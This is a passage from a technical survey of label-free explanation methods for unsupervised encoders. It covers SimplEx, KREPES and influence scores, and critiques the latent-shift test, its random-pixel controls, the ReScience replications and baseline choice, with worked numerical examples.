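SimplEx, from *Explaining Latent Representations with a Corpus of Examples* (2021), instead looks for a mixture of training examples that reproduces the representation. It chooses the weights λ¹, …, λᴺ that minimise

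‖f(x) − Σₙ λⁿ f(xⁿ)‖

where no weight is negative and the weights sum to 1. The weight λⁿ is the importance of example n.

Suppose the input's representation is (1, 1) and there are four training examples:

| Example | Representation | 1 / distance | One SimplEx mixture | Another SimplEx mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 0) | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B | (4, 0) | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0 |
| C | (0, 4) | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0 |
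| D | (2, 2) | 0.71 | 0 | 0.50 |

Both mixtures give (1, 1), since 0.25 × (4, 0) + 0.25 × (0, 4) = (1, 1) and 0.5 × (2, 2) = (1, 1). The SimplEx objective therefore has the same value for both, so the importance of example D can be anything from 0 to 0.5, even though D is among the closest neighbours.

With the digit autoencoder, infinitely many mixtures of examples will probably reproduce a typical point exactly. Its latent space has four dimensions, so five examples are always enough to reproduce a point inside the cloud of training representations, and Crabbé and van der Schaar mixed 1,000. Their algorithm starts with equal weights and adjusts them step by step, so the starting point and the number of steps partly determine which examples look important. This ambiguity is less of a concern with their SimCLR encoder, because an exact mixture is much harder to find in 512 dimensions.

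An input outside the cloud creates the opposite problem. For the representation (5, 5), the best mixture of A, B, C and D is the point (2, 2), which is 4.24 away. The weights still sum to 1 and look as convincing as before, so a user should always check this distance as well as the weights.

SimplEx can also show which features of each example matter to the mixture. It uses integrated Jacobians, which Möller and colleagues later applied to pairs of sentences.

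### Landmarks with negative scores

DKNN and SimplEx never give a negative score, so they cannot identify training examples that push a representation away. Zarvandi and colleagues' method, KREPES, allows negative scores. It explains a simpler model that approximates the encoder, in these steps:

1. Compute a kernel k(x, x′), which measures the similarity of two inputs by comparing the gradients of the encoder's output with respect to its weights.
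2. Choose a small set of training examples as landmarks, and write the representation as a sum over them, f(x) = Σₗ k(xₗ, x) Aₗ, plus a constant shift. Each Aₗ is a vector with as many coordinates as the representation.
3. Set the vectors Aₗ to starting values that depend only on the kernel and not on the self-supervised loss.
4. Take one step towards a lower self-supervised loss, using an approximate Hessian, and record the change ΔAₗ for each landmark.

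The step moves the representation of x by Σₗ k(xₗ, x) ΔAₗ, which splits exactly into one contribution per landmark. The influence score is the length of that contribution, with the sign of the kernel:

k(xₗ, x) ‖ΔAₗ‖

Zarvandi and colleagues interpret negative scores as repulsion. For a photograph of a brown bird in tall grass, several photographs of deer with similar backgrounds had strongly negative scores. They conclude that the training objective had suppressed the shared background to keep the bird apart from the deer.

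The formula does not quite support this conclusion, because it discards the direction of ΔAₗ. Suppose a landmark has the representation (1, 0) and its kernel value with the input is −0.5. If ΔAₗ = (2, 0), the landmark's contribution is (−1, 0), which moves the input away from the landmark. If ΔAₗ = (−2, 0), the contribution is (1, 0), which moves the input towards it. The score is −1 in both cases. A negative score therefore means that the two inputs are dissimilar according to the kernel, not necessarily that training pushed them apart. To measure repulsion, a user can project the contribution onto the direction from the input's representation to the landmark's. Another version of Zarvandi and colleagues' score similarly projects the contribution onto a direction that represents a concept such as "sea".

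KREPES also does not estimate the effect of removing a landmark. Zarvandi and colleagues state that they measure the shift the self-supervised loss causes relative to the kernel-based starting point. If the user replaced some landmarks, the remaining ones would get different vectors. An important training image that is not a landmark cannot appear in the explanation, and the landmarks have to account for its effect. With a million training images and about a thousand landmarks (the square root of a million), only about one image in a thousand can appear.

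### Resemblance and cause

Distance-based methods can use examples that weren't in the training set. *Explaining Latent Representations with a Corpus of Examples* presents this as an advantage of SimplEx, since a doctor could explain how a model represents a new patient by comparison with patients the doctor knows. But those patients may have had no effect on the model. A photograph from outside the training set gets the same distance score as a training photograph if the two have the same representation. The score is useful for understanding which examples the encoder treats as similar, but it doesn't identify the training data that made the encoder treat them that way.

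Removing an example from the training set has a definite effect, which is exactly zero for the unused photograph, so loss-based scores can be right or wrong about it. However, their formulas do not depend on whether an example was in the training set. At the same weights, an unused copy of a training photograph has the same gradient and therefore the same influence score. For the unused copy, the score estimates what adding it would have done, with the sign reversed. The score's causal meaning comes from knowing the training data and from the accuracy of the approximation, not from the use of gradients.

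Resemblance and cause do coincide in some simple models. A kernel density estimator, a classical method without a neural network, calculates the likelihood of an input by averaging its similarity to all the training examples. Kong and Chaudhuri show that the strongest proponents are then the nearest examples. With four training examples whose similarities to an input are 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0, the likelihood is 0.25, and removing each one has the following effect on the loss (the negative log-likelihood):

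| Similarity to the input | Likelihood after removal | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.133 | +0.63 |
| 0.3 | 0.233 | +0.07 |
| 0.1 | 0.300 | −0.18 |
| 0 | 0.333 | −0.29 |

The order is the same as for similarity. However, the third example is an opponent even though it slightly resembles the input, because removing it gives more weight to the closer examples. A distance score would correctly rank it third but would not show that it did harm.

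In a Gaussian mixture, which describes each cluster by its centre and spread, influence and distance can even rank training examples in different orders. Kong and Chaudhuri find that the strongest opponents of an input can come from its own cluster. A distant member of that cluster pulls the centre away and widens the spread, while an example in another cluster has almost no effect. A distance score would rank the harmful member above the example from the other cluster. Neural networks also fit shared parameters to all the data, so there is no general reason to expect the nearest training examples to be the most influential.

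Distance scores and removal scores can also differ when the training set contains duplicates. If the same photograph appears twice, both copies get a high distance score for a similar input. Removing one copy may change little because the other remains, so an accurate removal score could be low for both, even if removing them together would matter a lot.

### Rotations and stretches of the latent space

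Crabbé and van der Schaar prove that the DKNN and SimplEx scores do not change when the latent space is rotated, provided that the similarity function in DKNN does not depend on the axes. Adding the same constant to every representation also leaves these scores unchanged, because distances stay the same and the SimplEx weights sum to 1. The inner-product score for features can change when a constant is added.

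Loss-based scores have no such guarantee, because the loss stays the same only if the decoder undoes the rotation. If it does, and the rotation is in the encoder's last linear layer, that layer's gradients rotate the same way for every example, so their inner products and the TracIn scores do not change.

Stretching an axis of the representation can affect DKNN and TracIn in opposite ways, even when the decoder undoes the stretch and the output doesn't change. If the encoder doubles one coordinate and the decoder halves it again, that coordinate contributes four times as much to every squared distance. In TracIn, the gradients for the last-layer weights that produce this coordinate halve, so their contribution to the score falls to a quarter. The exact influence function would not change, because the inverse Hessian compensates for the stretch, but this no longer holds when the recursion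 stops after 100 updates. A SimplEx mixture that reproduces the representation exactly remains exact after any stretch, though an approximate mixture may change.

### What the scores cost

Pariza, Pal and colleagues (2023) repeated Crabbé and van der Schaar's experiments in *Reproducibility Study of "Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models"*. They report that influence functions took 18 hours for 1,000 training examples from the heartbeat data. The full heartbeat example-importance experiment used 22 hours of GPU time, compared with 3 hours for the digits and 2 for the SimCLR encoder. The SimCLR network has about 50 times as many weights as the heartbeat autoencoder, but its experiment included only distance-based methods.

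Much of the computing time for influence functions goes to the recursion. It starts from the gradient of the input being explained, so every new input needs another 100 updates. Each update also differentiates twice through the network, which is probably slow for an LSTM that reads 140 time steps one after another.

TracIn replaces the recursion with more gradients. Its computation grows in proportion to the number of training examples, checkpoints and weights, so scoring 60,000 digits at 10 checkpoints requires computing 600,000 training gradients, unless the user has stored them from an earlier explanation. Distance-based methods pass each training example through the encoder once, and the user then only has to store its representation, which is four numbers for a digit. Pariza and colleagues recommend DKNN for this reason. KREPES is in between. Its computation grows as n√n for n training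 examples, compared with at least n² for the same method without landmarks.

Several shortcuts use similarity between examples to reduce the computation needed to estimate influence. Kong and Chaudhuri suggest finding training examples similar to the input and computing VAE-TracIn only for those. This is reasonable for their digit model, where the strongest proponents and opponents tended to be close to the input. It is riskier for their model of CIFAR-10 photographs, where the strongest proponents tended to have unusually long latent vectors, so a search for near neighbours could miss them.

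*Influcoder* (Kachler, Sileo and Denis, 2026) trains a small encoder to reproduce gradient-based influence rankings for a language model. The encoder scores an example by the cosine between two representations, which is 35 times faster than computing influence from the language model's gradients. This score compares representations, as a distance does, but because the encoder is trained on influence estimates, it is better suited to questions about cause than an ordinary nearest neighbour. It can still reproduce errors in the gradient rankings and add its own.

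## The latent-shift test

The latent-shift test checks whether replacing the features a method scores highest moves the representation further than replacing features at random, as it should if the scores are correct. Crabbé and van der Schaar modelled it on pixel-flipping, a deletion test for image classifiers, but measured the shift in the representation rather than a class probability. In its catalogue of evaluation methods, DFKI, a German AI research centre, describes this kind of perturbation as a common strategy.

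### The procedure

For an input x, a baseline b and a method that scores features, the test works as follows:

1. Rank the features by score and select the top M.
2. Replace the selected features with their baseline values. If m is a list with 0 for every selected feature and 1 for every other feature, the masked input is x_M = m ⊙ x + (1 − m) ⊙ b.
3. Encode the masked input and record the latent shift, ‖f(x) − f(x_M)‖.
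4. Average the shift over all test inputs, repeat for several values of M, and plot the average against M.
5. Do the same with M randomly chosen features as a control.

A good ranking should produce a curve that rises steeply, slows once only unimportant features remain, and lies above the random curve. Only the middle of the plot is informative, because every ranking gives a shift of zero at M = 0 and ‖f(x) − f(b)‖ when M covers the whole input, leaving only the baseline.

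The test needs no labels and no decoder. It uses only distances, so rotating the latent space or adding a constant to every representation does not change the shift for a given mask. But doubling every representation doubles every shift, so raw shifts from different encoders are not comparable.

When scores can be negative, ranking features by absolute value suits the test better than ranking them from highest to lowest, because the test measures the size of a shift and not its direction. For example, the encoder f(x′) = 5 − 3x₁′ − x₂′ has one latent coordinate and maps the input (1, 1) to 1. With a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients on the inner product gives scores of −3 and −1. Masking feature 1 shifts the representation by 3, and masking feature 2 shifts it by 1. Ranking from highest to lowest puts feature 2 first and produces a shift of 1, which is worse than the average of 2 from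 masking a feature at random. Ranking by absolute value puts feature 1 first and produces a shift of 3.

### The original experiment

Crabbé and van der Schaar trained one encoder on each of three datasets and explained its representations with the inner-product versions of Saliency, Integrated Gradients and Gradient SHAP:

| Dataset | Encoder | Input | Size of representation | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
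| MNIST (handwritten digits) | Denoising autoencoder | 28 × 28 pixels | 4 | Black image |
| ECG5000 (heartbeats) | LSTM autoencoder | 140 time steps | 64 | Average normal beat |
| CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) | SimCLR with a ResNet-18 | 32 × 32 pixels | 512 | Blurred copy of the photograph |

As expected, the shift rose sharply over the first few features and then more slowly for all three encoders. Each method's top-ranked features moved the representation significantly further than random ones, and Integrated Gradients performed best on every encoder. Crabbé and van der Schaar conclude that the scores identify the features most relevant to the representation.

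The heartbeat result is narrower than the table suggests because it covers only abnormal beats. The autoencoder was trained on 2,919 normal beats and tested on the rest of the 5,000, all of which were abnormal. The test replaced each abnormal beat, piece by piece, with the average normal beat. A large shift is therefore evidence that the scores found the stretches that make the two representations differ, but the test doesn't measure how well the scores explain a normal beat.

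The plots include 95% confidence intervals, but each dataset had only one encoder, so the intervals can't show how much the curves would change with a retrained encoder. This variation turned out to matter for CIFAR-10.

Integrated Gradients also had an advantage in this test, because its scores and the masks used the same baseline. Its factor (xᵢ − bᵢ) usually gives low scores to features close to their baseline values, and replacing such features barely alters the input. Saliency lacks this factor, so it can rank a feature first because the encoder is very sensitive to it, even if the mask would barely change its value. That ranking is reasonable for small changes, but the test measures the effect of replacing features with the baseline. Multiplying each saliency score by (xᵢ − bᵢ) before ranking would make the comparison fairer without extra passes through the encoder, and might reduce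 the lead of Integrated Gradients.

### What the scores explain and what the test measures

The inner-product score explains g_x(x′) = ⟨f(x), f(x′)⟩, whereas the test measures a distance. The two are related by

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖² = ‖f(x)‖² + ‖f(x′)‖² − 2g_x(x′)

Since g_x(x) = ‖f(x)‖², this is the same as

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖² = 2[g_x(x) − g_x(x′)] + ‖f(x′)‖² − ‖f(x)‖²

The squared shift is twice the fall in the inner product plus the change in the representation's squared length, but the scores describe only the fall in the inner product. If masking also changes the length, even perfectly accurate scores can rank the features in the wrong order for the test.

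This happens in the three-feature encoder, where the contributions to the representation are (2, 0), (1, −2) and (0, 2), the representation is (3, 0), and the scores are 6, 3 and 0. With a baseline of zero, masking gives:

| Masked features | New representation | Fall in inner product | Latent shift | Fall in cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | (2, 2) | 3 | 2.24 | 0.29 |
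| 3 | (3, −2) | 0 | 2 | 0.17 |
| 1 and 2 | (0, 2) | 9 | 3.61 | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | (1, −2) | 6 | 2.83 | 0.55 |
| 2 and 3 | (2, 0) | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| All | (0, 0) | 9 | 3 | undefined |

In every row, the fall in the inner product equals the sum of the masked features' scores, so the scores are exact for g_x. But masking feature 3, which scores zero, moves the representation as far as masking feature 1, which scores 6, and masking feature 2 moves it furthest. The cosine gives another order, with feature 1 last.

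Masking the features in order of their scores gives shifts of 2, 3.61 and 3. Masking random features gives 2.08, 2.48 and 3 on average. The correct explanation of the inner product does slightly worse than chance with one feature masked and much better with two, so a tester who looked only at M = 1 would reject it.

The score-ordered curve also falls at the end because the representation is further from its original position when only feature 3 is visible than when nothing is visible. The latent shift measures how far the representation moves, not how much information the mask removes, so a larger shift doesn't always mean that more of the important input is gone.

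The table of feature pairs from the section on the inner product explains the mismatch. For this encoder, the squared shift is the sum of the entries whose row and column both belong to masked features. Masking features 2 and 3 gives 5 − 4 − 4 + 4 = 1. A feature's score, however, is the sum of its whole row, including the entries it shares with visible features. Feature 3's score is zero because feature 2 cancels its effect, but masking feature 3 while feature 2 stays visible removes only one of the two cancelling effects, so the representation moves.

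Explaining the squared shift itself does not fix the problem in this example. At a fraction α of the way from the baseline to the input, the encoder's output is (1 − α)f(x) away from f(x). The gradient of the squared distance therefore contains the factor 2(1 − α), which averages 1 along the line, so Integrated Gradients again gives 6, 3 and 0, apart from the sign. The problem remains because one number per feature cannot show which features cancel each other.

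Ranking features by the measured effect of masking each one alone can also fail. Feature 2 comes first, and features 1 and 3 tie for second. If feature 3 is ranked second, the second shift is only 1, far below the random average of 2.48.

The test and the scores agree when the encoder scales every representation to length 1, because the length terms then cancel and the squared shift is twice the fall in the inner product. None of the three encoders in the original experiment scales its representations this way.

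For other encoders, a tester can plot the fall in the inner product next to the latent shift, using the same masked inputs, because the latent shift alone cannot show whether a poor result comes from the attribution method or from the choice of function to explain. If masking the top-ranked features lowers the inner product much more than masking random ones but does not move the representation further, the attribution method has worked and the inner product was a poor choice of function. If the top-ranked features do no better than random ones on either measure, the attribution method is suspect.

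The added constant discussed earlier is an example of a poor choice of function. Adding (0, 3) to every representation leaves every shift in the table unchanged but puts features 1 and 3 first in the ranking. Masking both gives a shift of 2.83 instead of 3.61, even though the attributions are still exactly correct for the new inner product.

### Why random pixels are a weak control on digits

In an average MNIST image, about 150 of the 784 pixels contain ink, and the rest are black. The baseline is also black, so masking a black pixel doesn't change the image.

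Masking 5% of the image covers 39 pixels. If the tester picks them at random, only 39 × 150/784 ≈ 7.5 of them contain ink on average, and masking the other 31 or 32 has no effect because they are already black. Integrated Gradients gives every black pixel a score of exactly zero, so the top 39 pixels ranked by absolute value will normally all contain ink. The ranked mask therefore removes about five times as much ink as the random one. A random mask would have to cover 204 pixels, or 26% of the image, to remove as much.

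To see how misleading this can be, suppose that every ink pixel moves the representation by the same amount in the same direction. Then no ranking of the ink pixels is better than any other. The top 39 pixels from Integrated Gradients still produce 39/150 = 26% of the final shift, while 39 random pixels produce 5%. The method seems to beat chance by a factor of five, although it has only located the digit. Assigning random positive scores to the ink pixels and zero to the rest would do equally well without using the encoder.

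A better control masks random ink pixels. In this example, it would also produce 26% of the final shift, so Integrated Gradients would correctly show no advantage over it. The original MNIST result is therefore hard to interpret. The importance scores may well have identified the strokes that matter most to the encoder, but a large gap between the ranked and random curves would appear even if they had not.

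Random ink pixels are still slightly too easy to beat as a control. Pixels at the edge of a stroke are often grey, so masking them changes the input less than masking white ones, while Integrated Gradients favours bright pixels through the factor (xᵢ − bᵢ). A stricter control ignores the encoder and ranks features by |xᵢ − bᵢ|, which is how much masking changes each one. For digits, this masks the brightest pixels first.

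The stricter control also applies to the other two datasets. In a photograph with a large area of sky, blurring hardly changes most of the pixels, so a random mask wastes some of its selections on them, though fewer than on digits. For heartbeats, few time steps will exactly equal the average normal beat, so the random control is probably fairest there. But an abnormal beat may follow the average closely for long stretches and depart from it in one place, which ranking by |xᵢ − bᵢ| would find without the encoder.

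Controls that ignore the model can be hard to beat, as the squared feature value was on two datasets in Kauffmann and colleagues' clustering experiments. On MNIST with a black baseline, ranking pixels by their squared value gives the same order as ranking them by |xᵢ − bᵢ|.

### Where the curve flattens

Pariza and colleagues published a table of latent shifts that shows black pixels having no effect. They computed it for two kinds of VAE, the β-VAE and the TC-VAE, whose training encourages each latent coordinate to represent a separate property of the image. A constant β controls how strongly. These are four of the 24 configurations in their table, each averaged over five runs on MNIST:

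| Model | 5% masked | 10% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TC-VAE, β = 1 | 0.58 | 2.84 | 15.96 | 28.35 | 28.35 | 28.35 |
| TC-VAE, β = 10 | 1.17 | 3.16 | 9.73 | 15.04 | 15.04 | 15.04 |
| β-VAE, β = 1 | 0.86 | 5.12 | 24.97 | 40.81 | 40.81 | 40.81 |
| β-VAE, β = 10 | 0.51 | 1.34 | 4.55 | 7.35 | 7.35 | 7.35 |

In all 24 configurations, the shifts at 50%, 80% and 100% masking are identical to two decimal places, and so are their standard deviations over the five runs. The simplest explanation is that all the ink ranked in the top half of the pixels, so the image was completely black at 50% and further masking only replaced black pixels with black pixels.

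Pariza and colleagues don't name the attribution method behind these figures. Judging by the pattern, it was probably one that gives black pixels a score of zero, with the pixels ranked by absolute value. Saliency can give black pixels high scores, so it would probably leave some ink in the bottom half of the ranking. Ranking signed scores from highest to lowest would have put any ink pixels with negative scores after all the black ones, and the shift would have changed again between 80% and 100%.

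If a method gives black pixels a score of zero, its curve in the original MNIST test has to flatten once all the ink pixels are masked, however badly the method ranks them. Crabbé and van der Schaar count it in favour of the scores that the shift grows more slowly once the mask reaches less relevant pixels, but only the part of the curve before all the ink is masked can show whether the ranking is good. An average digit has about 150 ink pixels, so that part covers roughly the first 19% of the horizontal axis, and somewhat more for thick digits.

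In that part of the curve, the VAEs lack the expected steep start. For the TC-VAE with β = 1, the first 5% of pixels add 0.58 to the shift, the next 5% add 2.26, and the next 10% add 13.12. The rise accelerates over the first 20% in all 24 configurations. The first 39 pixels contain about a quarter of the ink in an average digit, but in the four models above they produce only 2% to 8% of the final shift.

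There are two plausible reasons. The ranking may have failed to put the most important pixels first, or the encoder may tolerate gaps in a stroke as long as enough of the digit remains, in which case masking any 39 pixels would barely move the representation. Masking random ink pixels would help distinguish between these explanations. If 39 random ink pixels produced far less than 2% of the final shift, the ranking would be good despite its slow start. The table includes no controls, so it doesn't show which explanation is correct.

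Raw shifts are also hard to compare across encoders. At 20% masking, the shift is 15.96 for the TC-VAE with β = 1 and 9.73 for the one with β = 10, but these are 56% and 65% of their respective final shifts. The raw numbers mostly reflect how far each encoder places a digit from a black image. Dividing each curve by its final value removes this difference in scale. It makes sense to do this for each input before averaging, since otherwise the inputs furthest from the baseline dominate the mean.

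### Four replications

In July 2023, the replication journal *ReScience C* published four studies of Crabbé and van der Schaar's paper. They were by Pariza and colleagues; Langezaal, Belleman and colleagues (2023), in *[Re] Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*; Papp, Wagenbach and colleagues (2023), in *Reproducibility Study of "Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models"*; and Garcarz, Giorkatzi and colleagues (2023), in *[Re] Reproducibility Study*.

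The latent-shift test is easy to repeat. Crabbé's *Welcome to lfxai's documentation!* lists a script that reruns it on each of the three datasets, and Langezaal and colleagues report using less than one GPU hour for all three. Papp and colleagues checked the code against the paper before running it. They report that perturbing the top-ranked features again moved the representation further than perturbing random pixels, and extended the code to more datasets.

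The results of Langezaal and colleagues and of Pariza and colleagues can be compared dataset by dataset:

| Dataset | Crabbé and van der Schaar | Langezaal and colleagues | Pariza and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Above random | Above random | Above random |
| ECG5000 | Above random | Above random | Above random |
| CIFAR-10 | Above random | At least two of three methods above random, with a different curve | No advantage over random |
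| Tiny ImageNet | | | Above random |
| Cora | | | No advantage over random |

The agreement on MNIST and ECG5000 means that the original results were not a fluke of one training run. But random pixels are still a weak control on digits, and the replications used the same control because they reused the original code. Every team using that control on digits would get the same favourable result.

Pariza and colleagues added a test on Tiny ImageNet, a collection of 64 × 64 colour photographs. They adapted the MNIST autoencoder to the larger images and gave it a representation of 16 numbers. As in the original experiment, the latent shift grew quickly at first and then more slowly, it exceeded the shift from perturbing random pixels, and Integrated Gradients ranked first. This result is more persuasive than a repeat of the MNIST experiment because the photographs do not share a large black background.

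#### The disagreement on CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 is the only one of these datasets with a contrastive encoder, and the three studies that describe their curves in detail each reached a different result. In the original experiment, all three attribution methods beat random masking. Pariza and colleagues found no advantage.

Langezaal and colleagues are less clear about which methods beat random masking. They write in their results section that Integrated Gradients and Gradient SHAP did, as in the original, but with curves of a different shape. In their discussion, they write that all three methods, including Saliency, beat it significantly. When they describe an email exchange with the original authors, they write that only Integrated Gradients truly matched the original result. The safest reading is that Integrated Gradients and Gradient SHAP beat random masking and that the evidence for Saliency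 is doubtful.

Both teams asked the original authors about the discrepancy. The authors suggested that the SimCLR encoders had different weights, possibly because training started from different random values. Pariza and colleagues didn't have the time or computing power to investigate this explanation.

Even if the guess is right, it does not make the original claim hold for this kind of encoder. The three teams used the same architecture, dataset and code, so a user who trains a fourth encoder cannot know in advance which of the three results to expect. The natural next experiment is to train perhaps ten SimCLR encoders from different starting weights and plot a curve for each. If most curves lie clearly above random, Pariza and colleagues probably had an unlucky encoder. If the curves fall on both sides of random, users need to check the scores for every encoder they train.

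These results don't show whether contrastive learning itself is the problem, because the comparison includes only one contrastive encoder design. Besides having a different training loss, the SimCLR network is much larger than the autoencoders, and its test used a blurred baseline. Masking random pixels may also disturb a photograph in ways that have little to do with the pixels' importance, which would raise the random curve.

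#### The citation graph

Pariza and colleagues' other failure was on Cora, a network of 2,708 academic papers linked by 5,429 citations. They trained a variational graph autoencoder, which learns a representation for every paper and predicts which papers are linked. They treated each paper as a feature and masked it by cutting all its links, so the baseline was a graph with no links. Masking top-ranked papers did not move the representations further than masking random ones, and Integrated Gradients was no longer the best method.

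They attribute this to gradient saturation, the flat-region problem that can make a saliency score zero, and argue that it is worse for links, which are either present or absent. Saturation could explain why Saliency fails, but it is a weaker explanation for Integrated Gradients, which is designed to avoid that problem. However, the path from the baseline passes through graphs with fractional links, such as 0.4 of a citation, which the encoder never saw in training. The encoder's gradients on these graphs may be a poor measure of what happens when a whole link disappears.

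The Cora result is also based on a single graph, and a random set of papers may happen to include some that are heavily cited. Cutting off a paper with fifty links would change the graph far more than cutting off an average paper, which has about four. On MNIST, averaging over 10,000 test images largely cancels out the variation between random draws. Repeating the random draw many times on Cora would show how much the control varies. Ranking papers by their number of links would add a control comparable to ranking pixels by |xᵢ − bᵢ|.

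## When masking itself misleads

An encoder trained on whole photographs has never processed one with hundreds of blacked-out spots. Such an image is out-of-distribution (unlike the training data), so the encoder's output for it may be almost arbitrary. A large latent shift can therefore mean that the mask removed something important, or only that the masked image was unusual.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, show how much accuracy a classifier can lose because masked images look unfamiliar. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each ImageNet photograph with the average colour. A classifier trained on intact photographs scored 76.68% on intact ones but only 0.5% on masked ones. A new classifier trained on photographs masked the same way scored 63.53%. The remaining pixels still contained most of the information,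 so most of the first classifier's drop in accuracy came from how unfamiliar the masked photographs looked.

Comparing a ranking with random pixels controls for some of the damage that masking does to the image, but the two masks may not damage it equally. Masking random pixels leaves small holes with hard edges all over the image, while masking one highlighted region removes a single patch. If the encoder is very sensitive to hard edges, random masking can change the representation more than masking the region that the representation depends on. A fairer control uses holes of a similar shape, such as the mask that the method produced for a different image.

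### Why the problem is worse without labels

Masking can move a representation a long way in a direction that no later task uses. A classifier's output, by contrast, has a known use, so if masking leaves the probability of "cat" unchanged, the mask didn't matter for that class.

Suppose an encoder's first coordinate separates the digits, while its second stays between −0.5 and 0.5 for real digits but changes sharply when strokes are broken. An image at (3, 0) moves to (1, 0) when a mask covers the loop of the digit, and to (3, 6) when a mask breaks the strokes in a few unimportant places. The latent shifts are 2 and 6, so the test rates the second mask as three times as important. But the second mask does not change the output of a classifier that uses only the first coordinate. Averaging can make this worse because latent shifts, unlike changes in probability, have no upper limit, and a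 few badly damaged images can dominate the mean.

*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) measures how unfamiliar a masked image is without using labels, by taking the distance between its features and those of the nearest training image. In the example, (3, 6) is at least 5.5 away from every real digit, but (1, 0) may be right next to one. A tester can plot this distance beside the latent shift and distrust the part of the curve where the distance is large. The check is probably less useful for the digit autoencoder, because its latent space has only four dimensions and 60,000 training images may fill it so densely that even a badly damaged digit lands near a real one.

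### The baseline favours some methods

Changing the baseline to fix this problem also changes which attribution method ranks first. Picard and colleagues show that this happens even with a linear model.

For the function g(x) = 2x₁ + 5x₂ at the input (4, 1), replacing a feature with zero lowers the output by 8 for feature 1 and by 5 for feature 2. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 instead changes the output by 1 and 2.5 on average. Feature 1 therefore matters more when masking with zeros, and feature 2 matters more when masking with noise. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives scores of 8 and 5, while Saliency gives 2 and 5, so each method does better on the test that matches its formula.

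Picard and colleagues state this as two general results for linear models. With a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients, RISE and two similar methods give the best possible deletion score. With added noise, Saliency and SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input) give the best possible score. The second proof has a sign error. Noise between 0 and 1 raises the output wherever the weight is positive, but a good deletion score requires the output to fall, so Saliency's ranking gives the worst score. The result does hold for tests that measure the size of the change, such as the latent-shift test, at least when all the weights have the same sign.

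A test on a ResNet-50 ranked more than 15 attribution methods by deletion, using 11 baselines that included zeros, average colours, noise and shuffled pixels. The ranking changed greatly with the baseline. Insertion gave more stable rankings, but about 80% of its score came from out-of-distribution images. Insertion starts from an all-baseline image, so it favours methods that quickly make the image look normal again. COCOA's insertion curves started from a blurred copy and may have the same problem.

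A good baseline should remove information while keeping the image close to the training data. None of the 11 baselines did both. Those that removed more information also pushed the images further from the training data. The ResNet-50 assigned a class with high confidence to most of the images containing only the baseline, so these images were not neutral inputs.

Crabbé and van der Schaar used a blurred baseline for CIFAR-10 that probably removes too little. They blurred images 32 pixels wide with a Gaussian 5 pixels wide, which removes detail but leaves the colours and rough layout. If an encoder recognises ships mainly by the blue around them, replacing the blue pixels with blurred ones hardly changes the image, so the encoder's representation shifts little even when an explanation correctly marks those pixels as important.

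Picard and colleagues propose computing a baseline for each model by searching for an image that makes every activation in the penultimate layer zero:

φ* = argmin ‖f(F⁻¹(r e^{iφ}))‖²

Here f is the network up to that layer and F⁻¹ is the inverse Fourier transform, which builds an image from waves. The search keeps the strengths r of the waves fixed at the dataset's average and adjusts only their positions φ. This baseline balanced removing information and staying familiar better than the fixed baselines did. Part of this advantage is built in, because both scores depend on the activations that the search brings to zero.

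The formula uses no labels, so a tester could apply it to an encoder. But it assumes that a representation of zero means "no information". Like the inner product's weights, this assumption is reasonable for the SimCLR encoder but arbitrary for the digit autoencoder.

#### A trial with input-dependent masks

Pariza and colleagues tried three variations of the latent-shift test on MNIST. The first kept the black baseline but multiplied each top-ranked pixel xᵢ by (1 − xᵢ)/max(x) instead of by zero. The other two also replaced the baseline with (1 − xᵢ)/max(x), which is roughly the negative of the image, and one of them multiplied this by random noise. None of the original trends held, including the advantage of top-ranked pixels over random ones. In two of the three variations, the shift stopped growing after 10% of the pixels.

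They attribute this to gradient saturation and conclude that masks and baselines should not depend on the input. The first variation doesn't fit that explanation, because it changed neither the encoder nor the baseline, so the attribution scores should have been the same as before. The formula should also have made little difference. If the brightest pixel has a value of 1, masking changes a pixel from xᵢ to xᵢ(1 − xᵢ), which turns white pixels black and leaves black ones black, as in the original test. Only grey pixels differ. For example, 0.5 becomes 0.25 instead of 0.

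Surprisingly, this small change removed the whole trend. Pariza and colleagues describe the mask as depending on each pixel's importance, but their formula uses the pixel's brightness, so the code may have done something else. The trial suggests that the test is fragile, but the reason is unclear.

### Removing features and training again

Hooker and colleagues' remedy, ROAR (short for "remove and retrain"), has three steps:

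1. Train a model and score the features of every training and test image.
2. Replace the top-scoring pixels of each image with the average colour.
3. Train a new model from random weights on the altered images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

The retrained model has learned from images with the same kind of holes, so a fall in accuracy should come from lost information. Hooker and colleagues used artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative, to show the benefit of retraining. They ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the uninformative ones first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed features, which made the ranking look good. When they retrained the model, accuracy stayed the same until they had removed all the uninformative features, 75% of the total.

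They then applied ROAR to ImageNet and two other photograph collections, training five networks for every setting. The plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than choosing pixels at random. Only VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, which combine gradients from many noisy copies of an image, did clearly better.

#### The label-free version

Crabbé and van der Schaar ran ROAR on the digit autoencoder. They removed the top-ranked pixels, trained a new autoencoder on the altered digits and measured its test loss instead of accuracy. The loss rose more than when they removed random pixels, and they take this as support for their latent-shift results.

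The support is weak because the random control is as easy to beat here as in the latent-shift test. The paper also doesn't specify whether the new autoencoder had to reconstruct the original digits or the altered ones. If it had to reconstruct the altered ones, the loss measures how hard the remaining fragments are to reproduce, not how much information the mask removed. A completely black image would then have a loss near zero.

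#### What retraining measures

ROAR retrains the model after removing features, so it measures whether the remaining data still contain the same information, not whether the original encoder used the removed features. Suppose two features are always equal, x₁ = x₂, and the encoder uses only x₁. A correct explanation gives x₁ all the importance and x₂ none. But if the tester removes x₁ from the data, a new autoencoder can learn to reconstruct the input equally well from x₂, so the correct explanation fails the test.

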